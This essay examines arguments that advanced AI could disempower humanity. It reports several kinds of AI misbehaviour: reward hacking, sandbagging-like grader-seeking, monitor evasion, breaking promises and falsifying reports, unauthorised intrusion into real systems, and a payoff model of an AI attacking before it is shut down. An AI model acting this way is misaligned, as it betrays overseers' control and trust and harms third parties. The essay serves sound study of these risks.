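Some well-known sceptics think the whole worry comes from treating machines as if they were animals. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Humans have both because they descend from social primates, among whom a clever individual could rise in the group and leave more offspring. AI has no such ancestry, so it would want to dominate only if somebody built that in. LeCun has also cited orangutans, which are nearly as clever as people's other close relatives but live mostly alone and don't try to rule one another. (Adult males do fight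 over females.)

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He defines intelligence as the ability to find ways to reach a goal, and points out that the goal must come from somewhere else. Richards and colleagues add that biologists mostly use the word "dominance" for relations within a species. They suspect that people who imagine a ranking of species are showing primate habits of mind.

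This objection is a good reply to the claim that an AI would be malicious or seek conquest for its own sake. It also weakens the evidence from human history. If people took over the planet partly because they evolved to be ambitious, we can infer less from their history about what an unambitious mind would do with the same abilities.

But Russell's robot has no ambition either. It interferes with the switch only because that helps it fetch coffee, and by Pinker's own definition a more intelligent robot would be better at noticing ways to reach its goal. Zador and LeCun could reply that no sensible engineer would give a powerful machine one goal and no limits. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people will build AI, so it is more an objection to premise 5 than to premise 4.

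The argument that an AI would seek power as a means to its other goals also doesn't show that it would harm people. Companies want money, which is useful for almost everything, and most of them earn it by selling things. An AI that wanted resources would likewise have a reason to get them in the easiest way, which might be to leave people alone or pay them.

### Living alongside a stronger species

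Very unequal species often get along because each is useful to the other. People could wipe out honeybees, but they house and feed them because many crops need pollinating. In the Ethiopian highlands, monkeys called geladas let wolves wander through their herds. The wolves could easily take a young gelada, but they hunt rodents instead. The biologist Vivek Venkataraman and his colleagues found that wolves caught a rodent in 67% of their attempts among geladas and in 25% when they hunted alone.

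These arrangements last only as long as they suit the stronger party, and they protect only those it finds useful. People look after honeybees, but many wild bees are in decline, partly because of insecticides and the loss of meadows.

The harm people do to other species has grown with human power. This weakens the argument that catastrophe is rare because people have ignored most species, and some, such as plankton, have mostly come to no harm. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and his colleagues estimated that wild mammals make up only about 4% of the total weight of the world's mammals, while people make up about 36% and their livestock about 60%. Human dominance has greatly increased the total weight of cattle, but it has also put them in a position nobody would choose.

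Mountain gorillas are a more encouraging case. Their number rose from about 680 in 2008 to more than 1,000 in 2018, because people guarded them, treated their injuries and paid a lot of money to see them. The gorillas had nothing to offer in return except that people found them interesting. Grauer's gorilla, a relative that lives in the eastern Congo, didn't get the same protection and lost more than half its population within about 20 years to war, hunting and mining. So a fairly small amount of concern can save a weaker species, provided that people act on it where the harm happens.

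A superintelligence might also avoid the conflict by leaving. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asks why it would fight eight billion people over one planet when the rest of the solar system is uninhabited and rich in energy and metal. He thinks it inconsistent to imagine an AI that can invent a way to defeat humanity but not a way to avoid fighting it. He adds that an AI that valued knowledge might treat life on Earth as a store of information built up over four billion years.

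This is a fair objection to treating extinction as certain. But the AI would have to start on Earth, where its rockets and factories would need the same electricity and metals that people use. It could also expand elsewhere and still use Earth, just as Europeans kept farming Europe after settling in America. If it left people free, they might build another superintelligence, which could be a far more serious rival than humans.

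Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI that was collecting the rest could leave people their share and lose almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who wants a halt to advanced AI development, answered this argument in 2024 by pointing out that Bernard Arnault, one of the world's richest men, doesn't give $77 to whoever asks, even though $77 is about the same fraction of his fortune. Yudkowsky is right that being able to spare something easily isn't a motive for giving it up, but the example of the gorillas suggests that a weak motive may be enough when the sacrifice is small.

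### What trade requires

People often respond to the suggestion that AIs might trade with humans by saying that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Grace (2023) argues that ants have plenty to offer, and that we don't trade with them for another reason. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops or check behind walls for smoke. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar, so perhaps $5 a day would tempt them away from foraging. Grace estimates that they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs for that amount, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

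People can't hire ants because they can't tell an ant what they want or what they would give in return, and an ant may not remember a deal for five minutes. Even a simple bargain, such as a plate of honey in the garden if the ants all left the house, would help both sides. AIs and people can talk to each other, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them. Grace concedes that another obstacle might, because AI may eventually do everything that people can, whereas ants can do things that people can't.

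Economists reply to that concession with the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 chips or 100 meals, while a person can make one chip or ten meals. The AI is better at both. But it gives up a whole chip for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. Both therefore benefit if the person trades meals to the AI for anything between a tenth of a chip and a whole chip each.

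Suppose a person and an AI each want five meals an hour and as many chips as possible. (The AI might use the meals to pay other workers.) The person makes ten meals and sells five to the AI for two chips.

| Each hour | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 95 chips, 5 meals | 98 chips, 5 meals |
| Person | 0.5 chips, 5 meals | 2 chips, 5 meals |

Together they have 4.5 more chips than before and just as many meals, although neither of them has become any better at anything.

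The example leaves out what it takes to keep the person alive. Suppose the land, water and power that support a person for an hour could instead run another copy of the AI for 12 minutes. That copy would make 20 meals, while the person makes only ten, so an AI that could take those resources would do better to take them than to trade. If the resources could run the copy for only three minutes, it would make five meals, and the person would be worth keeping. The break-even point is six minutes, the time the AI needs to make ten meals.

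If the AI became ten times better at making meals, the break-even point would fall from six minutes to 36 seconds, but becoming ten times better only at making chips would leave it unchanged. The break-even point therefore depends on how good AI becomes at the work it would otherwise buy from people.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that whether an AI gains more from trading with people or harming them depends largely on which resource is scarce. They imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, because people don't run on chips and it can use the computing time it saves to find more primes. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it may do best to seize the power supply and let them "starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would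 solve its energy shortage, for example by inventing fusion reactors. They also argue that trade becomes more valuable to an AI as its own time becomes more valuable. That holds only if its skill at maintaining servers lags well behind its skill at finding primes.

Something similar has already happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. They could still pull a cart as well as ever, but a tractor did the work without needing a field of oats. Unlike horses, people can own property. Someone who owned land or a power station could live by renting it out even when nobody wanted their labour, so long as the AIs respected the ownership. Comparative advantage shows that both sides do better with trade than without it, but not that the stronger side does better by trading than by stealing.

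### Legal rights as a peace settlement

Salib and Goldstein want to make theft the worse option by giving AIs legal rights. They focus on moderately powerful AIs, which people can't reliably control but which would run a real risk in attacking people. At present, a company would own such an AI. If the AI's goals overlapped with the company's by 40%, the company would want to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80%. The AI could foresee this and would have a reason to strike before it was replaced, and people could foresee that too.

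The paper represents the situation with invented payoffs. For people, "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This has the same structure as the game between two selfish AIs. Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both would prefer peace. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

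A right not to be shut down, modelled on animal welfare laws, would help only in some cases. Suppose people keep making the AI work for them but treat it better. The AI will accept this if it gets more than the 1,000 it could expect from a war. People will agree only if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Both conditions can be met if the total is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999. The AI would also doubt that people would keep honouring a right that cost them money. People, in turn, would be tempted to attack early if they expected the AI to grow stronger.

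The paper therefore proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, all of which companies already have. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time and keep what it earned. In the model, each exchange gives each side 3 points, and the exchanges can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade also discourages violence between groups of people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have had less religious violence. Trade doesn't guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

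The paper admits that peace is still not the only stable outcome. If one side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack first. Let T be the total that each side would gain from trade, and q the probability that the other side attacks. Trading is then better only if

(1 − q)(T − 5,000) > 1,000q.

If trade is worth 10,000 in total, people should trade as long as they think an attack is less than 83% likely. If it is worth only 5,001, they should attack unless they are at least 99.9% sure that the other side won't. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs the rights would show that people meant to keep the peace. But an AI that knew how often strong states had broken their treaties with weaker peoples might want more proof.

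Another difficulty is that the model counts an exchange in the distant future as fully as one today. The two writers say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only if the players are extremely patient. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/0.001, or 3,000 points, so no number of exchanges can beat 5,000. A steady 0.1% chance that each exchange is the last has the same effect. Larger gains from each trade would solve the problem, so the case for peace depends on how much people have to sell compared with how much there is to seize.

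An AI might also trade peacefully, grow rich and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous, and would give it no right to privacy, to copy itself freely or to improve itself. They also argue that giving rights to moderately powerful AIs can hardly make matters worse, since war is practically certain without them. That conclusion follows from the payoffs they assume. If people could in fact have kept such an AI under control, letting it own property and build wealth could make matters worse.

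Their case is about human safety and doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, Degroot (2026) argues that people may have moral duties to intelligent machines and compares the exploitation of AI to colonialism.

Peace might also leave people with very little. In the paper's example, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% and people 4%. A deal would still be better for both than war, but the AIs would have no reason to offer people much more than 4%.

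### Humans who serve ants

Even a stronger party that wanted only to treat the weaker one well might fail. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had managed to make humans serve ant interests as the ants understand them. Seven such humans describe their arrangements in short memoirs, and each arrangement goes wrong in a different way.

In the first scenario, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, because no ant could ask them to, and when an infection arrives the colonies die. In the second scenario, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this or understood it afterwards.

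Safer rules leave most of what humans could do unused. If humans may only give advice, they can tell the ants where food is, but they can't explain a fungus. If they may only do things that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the nest, but they can't use a fungicide. In another memoir, the humans may do anything that leaves the anthill as it is, and they fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it. The ants remain on Earth, and nobody can find out whether they would have liked to see another planet.

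The last memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It sends some ants off at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant. The Council could instead decide for itself what is good for ants, but then the ants would have no say. He thinks people might be more comfortable with this if there are moral facts that a superintelligence could discover, though he points out that those facts might favour replacing humanity with lizards.

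People already treat mountain gorillas rather like this. Vets dart and treat injured gorillas, and park authorities decide where gorillas may live. The gorillas are better off for it but don't know that anyone is making these decisions. They are disempowered by the definitions used for the five premises, and it is hard to say what more their guardians could do about that, because nobody can explain the options to a gorilla.

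How far this applies to people depends on the size of the gap. Conitzer suspects that many researchers working to make AI serve human interests are picturing a machine much closer to human level, whose plans people could still judge with effort and help. Computer scientists did this in 2026 when they worked through an AI's spanning-tree algorithm, something no ant could have done. A superintelligence that wished people well could likewise explain its plans to them and accept a refusal, but it would then have to give up any plan it couldn't explain, as the humans did with the fungicide.

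## The difference that people build and train AIs

Carlsmith writes that humans came out of an evolutionary process "that chimpanzees did nothing to intentionally steer", while people will control many aspects of how they build new AI agents and what power they give them. He considers this a bigger weakness in the species comparison than the fact that chimpanzees never ruled the mice. The objection also applies to the other two comparisons, because the Aztecs could not choose what the Spaniards wanted and people could not choose the motives of arriving aliens.

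Premise 5 is that the way people build and train AIs will not prevent a conflict of aims. If it is false, the argument fails however capable AIs become. Carlsmith leaves open whether the premise is true, noting that control over a process may not be enough to get the outcome you want. Dog breeders, to take a mild example, have made most dogs friendly without understanding how a dog's brain works, but some dogs still bite. People can live with that failure rate because dogs can't take control from their owners.

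### What AI companies control

A company that builds a model chooses the text the model learns from and the behaviour that training rewards. The company can test the model for months, return it to an earlier state, refuse to release it, or switch off the computers it runs on.

Companies already use these powers to give models a character. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic began "character training" with its Claude 3 models in 2024, to make them more curious, open-minded and thoughtful. In June 2026 OpenAI reported a more careful test. Researchers wrote realistic conversations that put traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure, and mixed a small number of these conversations into a model's reinforcement learning. The model did better than a comparison model on more than 80% of over 50 tests of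 good behaviour, and many of those tests covered matters that the conversations had not. We should expect roughly this result if makers can choose an AI's character.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how such control works and where it fails. In February, staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that hadn't mentioned one. It had also learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Unlike parents or dog breeders, the company could undo recent training. It discarded three days of it, went back to a copy from before the habit appeared, and changed the tasks.

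By spring, however, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use because they were broken, set up wrongly, or possible for a model to cheat on. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning a model writes down before acting. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

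To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems, interfered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic sells did anything so severe. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the faulty tasks caused the change. This is encouraging for companies that find their faulty tasks, but worrying otherwise, because a company can train a dangerous model without intending to.

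Testing is also less reliable than it sounds, because a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would pass. OpenAI writes that more capable models seem more aware of their situation, and that some models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. Each company also controls only its own models, so one company's caution doesn't protect people from models that another company builds in haste.

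### Whether training resembles evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think these powers are far from sufficient. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) compares training to natural selection, which favoured whatever helped our ancestors to leave descendants but produced people who care about other things too. People have a taste for sugar and fat, and later invented ice cream. They also enjoy sex and use contraception. An observer of early humans could hardly have predicted either invention. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a company that rewards helpfulness will similarly get an AI with a tangle of wants that happened to produce helpful behaviour during training. Once the AI has more power, they argue, it will satisfy those wants in ways that are just as hard to predict.

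Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", as quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, takes the same position. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that a superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals", and that if researchers build one with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

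Matthew Barnett, who also disputed Kokotajlo's account of the Spanish conquests, founded Mechanize with his two co-authors. The company makes training environments for AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They call the book's case "more of an extended metaphor than an argument". They say its main chapter on misalignment has about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens, over 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, and almost no experiments. They also argue that evolution and training work differently.

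Evolution could change only the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and none of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the method used to train AIs, repeatedly adjusts all of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, to improve its score. Barnett and colleagues therefore liken evolution to somebody who designs a method of learning but doesn't choose the lessons. They think gradient descent is much closer to the lessons themselves. A child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably grow up to think so too.

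The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution is the wrong comparison, for much the same reason. In his account, genes set up a brain's way of learning and some basic rewards, and people learn the rest from experience. People like ice cream because their brains rewarded them when they ate it. A company that didn't want an AI to acquire a particular taste could avoid rewarding it for that taste. Evolution couldn't do this because it had no foresight and no way to intervene during anyone's lifetime.

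Pope and Barnett seem right that the history of human evolution, taken alone, tells us little about trained models. But their argument doesn't show that companies will get what they want. Gradient descent can adjust every parameter, but only towards a higher score. If parents punish every lie they detect, one child may come to value honesty, and another may learn to lie only when the parents can't find out. The parents see the same behaviour from both. Similarly, if two motives lead to the same actions throughout training, they earn the same score, and gradient descent can't favour one over the other.

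### Minds made from human writing

A language model learns to speak from more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, whereas arriving aliens would have no history in common with humans. Barnett and colleagues think this training affects how models misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident as evidence of "alien drives", including a model that resorted to blackmail, a model that regularly cheated on programming tasks, a chatbot that flattered its users excessively and another that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues point out that people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was a person. They argue that the list fits a theory of "human drives" better, and that most conversations with models include no such behaviour.

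Yudkowsky and Soares answer that models are "noisy sources of evidence" about their own motives, because companies first train them to imitate people and then repeatedly train them to present themselves as friendly. Just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, an AI could write like a kind person without being kind. They also argue that many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and that most of those goals would turn out badly if the AI pursued them with great power.

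Barnett and colleagues reply that, by that reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, since there are many possible motives for sharing food. They are right that a long list of possible goals proves little by itself, because training doesn't pick goals at random. But their example is weaker than it looks. We trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, who have brains like ours and very rarely poison the office. The two sides disagree about whether that knowledge carries over to AIs.

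Even if an AI had human motives, that would be only modestly reassuring. A commenter on the essay observes that a person who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster, probably by being selfish. Cortés had recognisably human motives for conquering the Aztecs. A humanlike AI would be easier to predict and reason with, but that does not mean people could safely hand it control.

### Working for the grader

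The clearest evidence on what training does to a model's motives comes from experiments on reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking, which means working out what would earn a high score and acting accordingly, from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. An AI trained on a boat-racing game reward-hacked by driving in circles, though it had no concept of being scored. A reward-seeker may behave well. For instance, it may decide not to cheat because the grader, the automated process that marks its work, would probably detect it.

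A model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score will act alike whenever helping earns the high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and transcripts. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the second, these preferences were swapped. A copy that followed the leadership would be honest only after training on the first set, and a copy that followed the grader only after training on the second. The researchers instilled these beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a statement in its instructions as a test.

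They first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or the leadership, and it mostly identified which of these a model had been trained to please. Then they applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by using that tool.

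| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewarded task completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result. The researchers also tested trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 tests, the grader's influence increased during training, while the balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little. The model had apparently become more responsive to its grader in particular, not just to authority in general.

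There are several reasons for caution. On two of the four main programming tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed. These versions of o3 also lacked the safety training given to the product OpenAI sold. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it hardly overturns the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

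In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, including Meinke, have since set out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training, and tested it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

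Varied training can favour reward-seeking, the strategy of working out what the grader wants, over habits that suit only one kind of task. Suppose a model makes 10,000 successful attempts during training. If they are all at one kind of task, training can reinforce a habit specific to that task 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, training can reinforce each such habit only ten times, but it could still reinforce reward-seeking 10,000 times. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, enough variety also lets reward-seeking win even if it was very rare at the start.

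This is awkward for developers, because varied training is how they make a model generally useful. When a model learns the wrong lesson, developers usually add examples in which the right and wrong lessons lead to different scores. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work on a reward-seeker, since one that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on the new examples too.

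The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug* summarises the view of its guest, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, that current models mostly seek reward and are not covertly pursuing a lasting goal. He warns, though, that a model with such a goal could look just like one that was only trying to pass a test. A model with a lasting goal would have good reason to please the grader as long as the grader could change it.

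### Reckless models in real systems

In 2026 some models also did harm outside the laboratory. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In July the company had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. By September it thought it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

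Anthropic's researchers replayed the incidents from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Claude Mythos 5, which they found the most worrying, had explained away strong signs that it was dealing with the real world. Clearer signs made it more willing to admit that it might do harm but hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made that model much less likely to continue. An unreleased model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but in most of the replays it carried on.

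The assessment calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to conceal anything, no cooperation with other AIs and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In some cases the models had tried to stop. The models' behaviour resembles the Hugging Face incident, in which agents did serious damage to pass a test, and is quite different from that of the secret enemy in many AI stories. People with ordinary aims often cause disasters in the same way, by convincing themselves that a shortcut is safe.

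The finding about concealment covers only those four incidents. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Biased reasoning also makes models harder to supervise. Anthropic tested whether its new automated monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's arguments that the surroundings were simulated. Another, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. An AI can therefore mislead its supervisors unintentionally when its mistaken reasoning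 is persuasive.

### Arriving a version at a time

Unlike aliens, who might turn up fully formed on a known date, AIs come in versions a few months apart, and people can study each one before they build the next. Barnett and colleagues expect this to make AI safer in the way it made cars and aeroplanes safer, because engineers will see faults and fix them. They reject the idea of a sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable, and give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody can just switch it off but it can't conquer the world. They expect AIs to stay in this middle range for a long time, which would leave time to correct mistakes.

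Anthropic's tests of later models give this view some support. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, acted this way about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement within months, though 30% is still high. Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning, but found that adding more alignment tasks to training reduced it. It is hard to know how much of the improvement carries over to the real world. In a close simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

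Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the important change comes when an AI becomes strong enough to defeat humanity. Before then, people can test their methods and survive failures, but afterwards they might not survive even one. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try." They compare approaching this point slowly to raising captive dragons, which will roast their owners once they mature, however slowly that happens. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows anything about raising dragons, whereas developers have made language models much more controllable from one version to the next.

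The faults of weaker AIs matter here only if they are the ones that would make stronger AIs dangerous. Recklessness probably is such a fault, and companies can find it early because it shows in a model's behaviour. A disposition to turn on people only when doing so would succeed is much harder to find, because a weak AI that had it would behave well. Suppose that a safe AI would pass today's tests 99% of the time, and an AI with this disposition would pass 95% of the time. A pass would then raise the odds that the AI was safe by a factor of only 99/95, or about 1.04. Barnett and colleagues could fairly object that this theory explains good behaviour as easily as bad, which makes it hard to refute, but it could still be true.

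Learning from each version also takes time. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company only found it in August, after a first search of about 141,000 records missed it. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of the tasks AI can complete almost quadruples in seven months. By the time people understand one version's faults, they may be using a much stronger version.

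Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects that better graders and fewer chances to cheat will help for the next few generations of models (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AIs will work out a solution while they improve themselves, which means trusting AIs with the problem before anyone has solved it.

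The evidence so far goes against the strongest form of the pessimists' claim, that the results of training are practically impossible to predict. The failures of 2026 fall into a few recognisable kinds, and changes to training made them more or less common, much as the researchers expected. But developers still can't verify why a model behaves well, and Anthropic's checks before release didn't reveal how reckless Mythos 5 could be. Premise 5 is therefore plausible but unproven. It doesn't require safe AI to be impossible; in Carlsmith's version of the argument, safe AI need only be much harder to build than AI that merely looks good enough to use.

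## How much the comparison can prove

Much of the evidence for the five premises comes from cases other than AI, such as gorillas, the Aztec empire and dog breeding. Drawing conclusions about AI from these cases is arguing by analogy, which means inferring that two things alike in some known ways are probably alike in another. Such arguments have led to discoveries and to many mistakes, and philosophers have a fairly good account of what separates the good ones from the bad.

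### What makes an analogy strong

In the 1930s the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing the drug now called pethidine, which he hoped would relieve muscle spasms. He noticed that mice given the drug held their tails in an S-shaped curve, which he had otherwise seen only with morphine. He guessed that pethidine might also relieve pain, as morphine does, and later tests on animals and people proved him right.

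The philosopher Mary Hesse explained in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) why some similarities support a conclusion and others don't. She distinguished the similarities between two things from the usually causal connections among the features of each one. A shared feature helps us predict an outcome only if it is connected to that outcome. The curved tail was a good sign because the same action on the nervous system produces both the curve and the pain relief. If Schaumann had noticed only that both drugs were white powders, he would have learned nothing about pain relief.

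Paul Bartha developed this into two tests in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). The person making the argument must say how the shared features led to the outcome in the known case, and there must be no difference that would stop the same thing from happening in the new case. An analogy that passes both tests makes its conclusion plausible enough to investigate but doesn't prove it, which is why Schaumann still had to test the drug.

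| Comparison | What produced the outcome | Does AI share it? | Possible critical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans accumulated knowledge that gorillas could neither follow nor match. | Partly. AIs can copy skills exactly, but people can still study what AIs discover. | Gorillas had no influence on what humans became. |
| Civilisation | The Spaniards had ships, horses and many local allies, and disease weakened their opponents. | Partly. AIs might find human allies, but people control nearly all the computers AIs run on. | The Aztecs could not test, retrain or switch off the Spaniards. |
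| Alien | Nobody knows, because nobody has met an alien. | Nobody can say. | People build AIs and train them on human writing. |

The alien comparison fails the first test because it has no known outcome to explain. The other two do reasonably well, provided we credit human dominance to shared knowledge as well as brains, and the Spanish victories to allies as well as weapons.

Three entries in the last column give much the same difference, which is that people make AIs. Whether that difference is critical depends on premise 5, which the comparisons can't settle. For example, pointing out what happened to the gorillas doesn't answer an engineer who says that companies will train AIs to be safe.

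### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that people should largely stop relying on analogies when discussing AI risks. He collected ten examples from well-known writers and speakers, who likened AI or its dangers to octopuses, nuclear weapons, an engineered virus, an unseen actress and the sorcerer's apprentice, among other things.

Barnett complains that people choose a comparison for the image it evokes. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra said in an interview that training an AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is a good example of how a carefully raised animal can turn on its owner, but he sees no reason to prefer it for showing how likely AI is to do the same, except that it is more frightening.

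His other complaint is that people can mistake a comparison for a model of how AI works. Someone who hears that AI is like an alien may picture a being with no human history or concepts, and perhaps a Hollywood invader. People disagree about how closely AIs will resemble this picture, and the comparison provides no evidence on the question.

Barnett also thinks people who worry about AI are less strict with comparisons that support their own view than with those that don't. They rightly reject comparisons with Google Maps, because engineers wrote that program's instructions and nobody writes an AI's behaviour that way. But in his experience, likening AI to domesticated animals draws far more objections than likening it to aliens, though people at least know something about domesticated animals.

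He accepts analogies as a way to explain an idea, but he thinks people who use them as evidence should gather all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones, and work out how often the outcome occurred. This standard is sound but hard to apply, because somebody has to decide which cases are relevant, and that choice largely determines the answer. Slightly under one in ten of the species that people have introduced to new places are known to have done harm there, whereas the two largest empires in the Americas both fell to the Spaniards.

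Barnett ended with his own picture of the future, in which AIs are "born directly into our society", fill roles that people designed for them, and become friends to hundreds of millions of people. One commenter replied that this makes readers think of children, who mostly grow up to be decent. The same future would alarm a reader who had just been told that AIs are incomprehensible alien minds, because they would be everywhere and constantly talking to people. Barnett answered, correctly, that he had labelled the passage as a picture and not an argument. But the commenter was right that a plain description can contain a hidden comparison, and that an open comparison is easier to challenge.

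Another critic doubted that anyone can do without comparisons, since nobody can observe an AI that doesn't exist yet and every forecast has to start from something else. Barnett had called his picture a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. The critic called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", because it assumes that future AI will be like present AI and leaves open what kind of trend to extend. The choice of trend can change a forecast greatly. By METR's measure, the longest task that AI could complete half the time went from about one hour to 27 hours in 20 months (though METR changed the tasks in between). Adding the same number of hours over the next 20 months would bring it to 53 hours, while multiplying by the same factor would bring it to 729.

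Others defended the alien comparison as a way to acknowledge that nobody knows how future AI will behave. Friendly aliens are as easy to imagine as hostile ones, while someone who expects future AI to be like today's chatbots may be much too confident. This defence would be stronger if people pictured aliens with an open mind, but Barnett doubts that they do.

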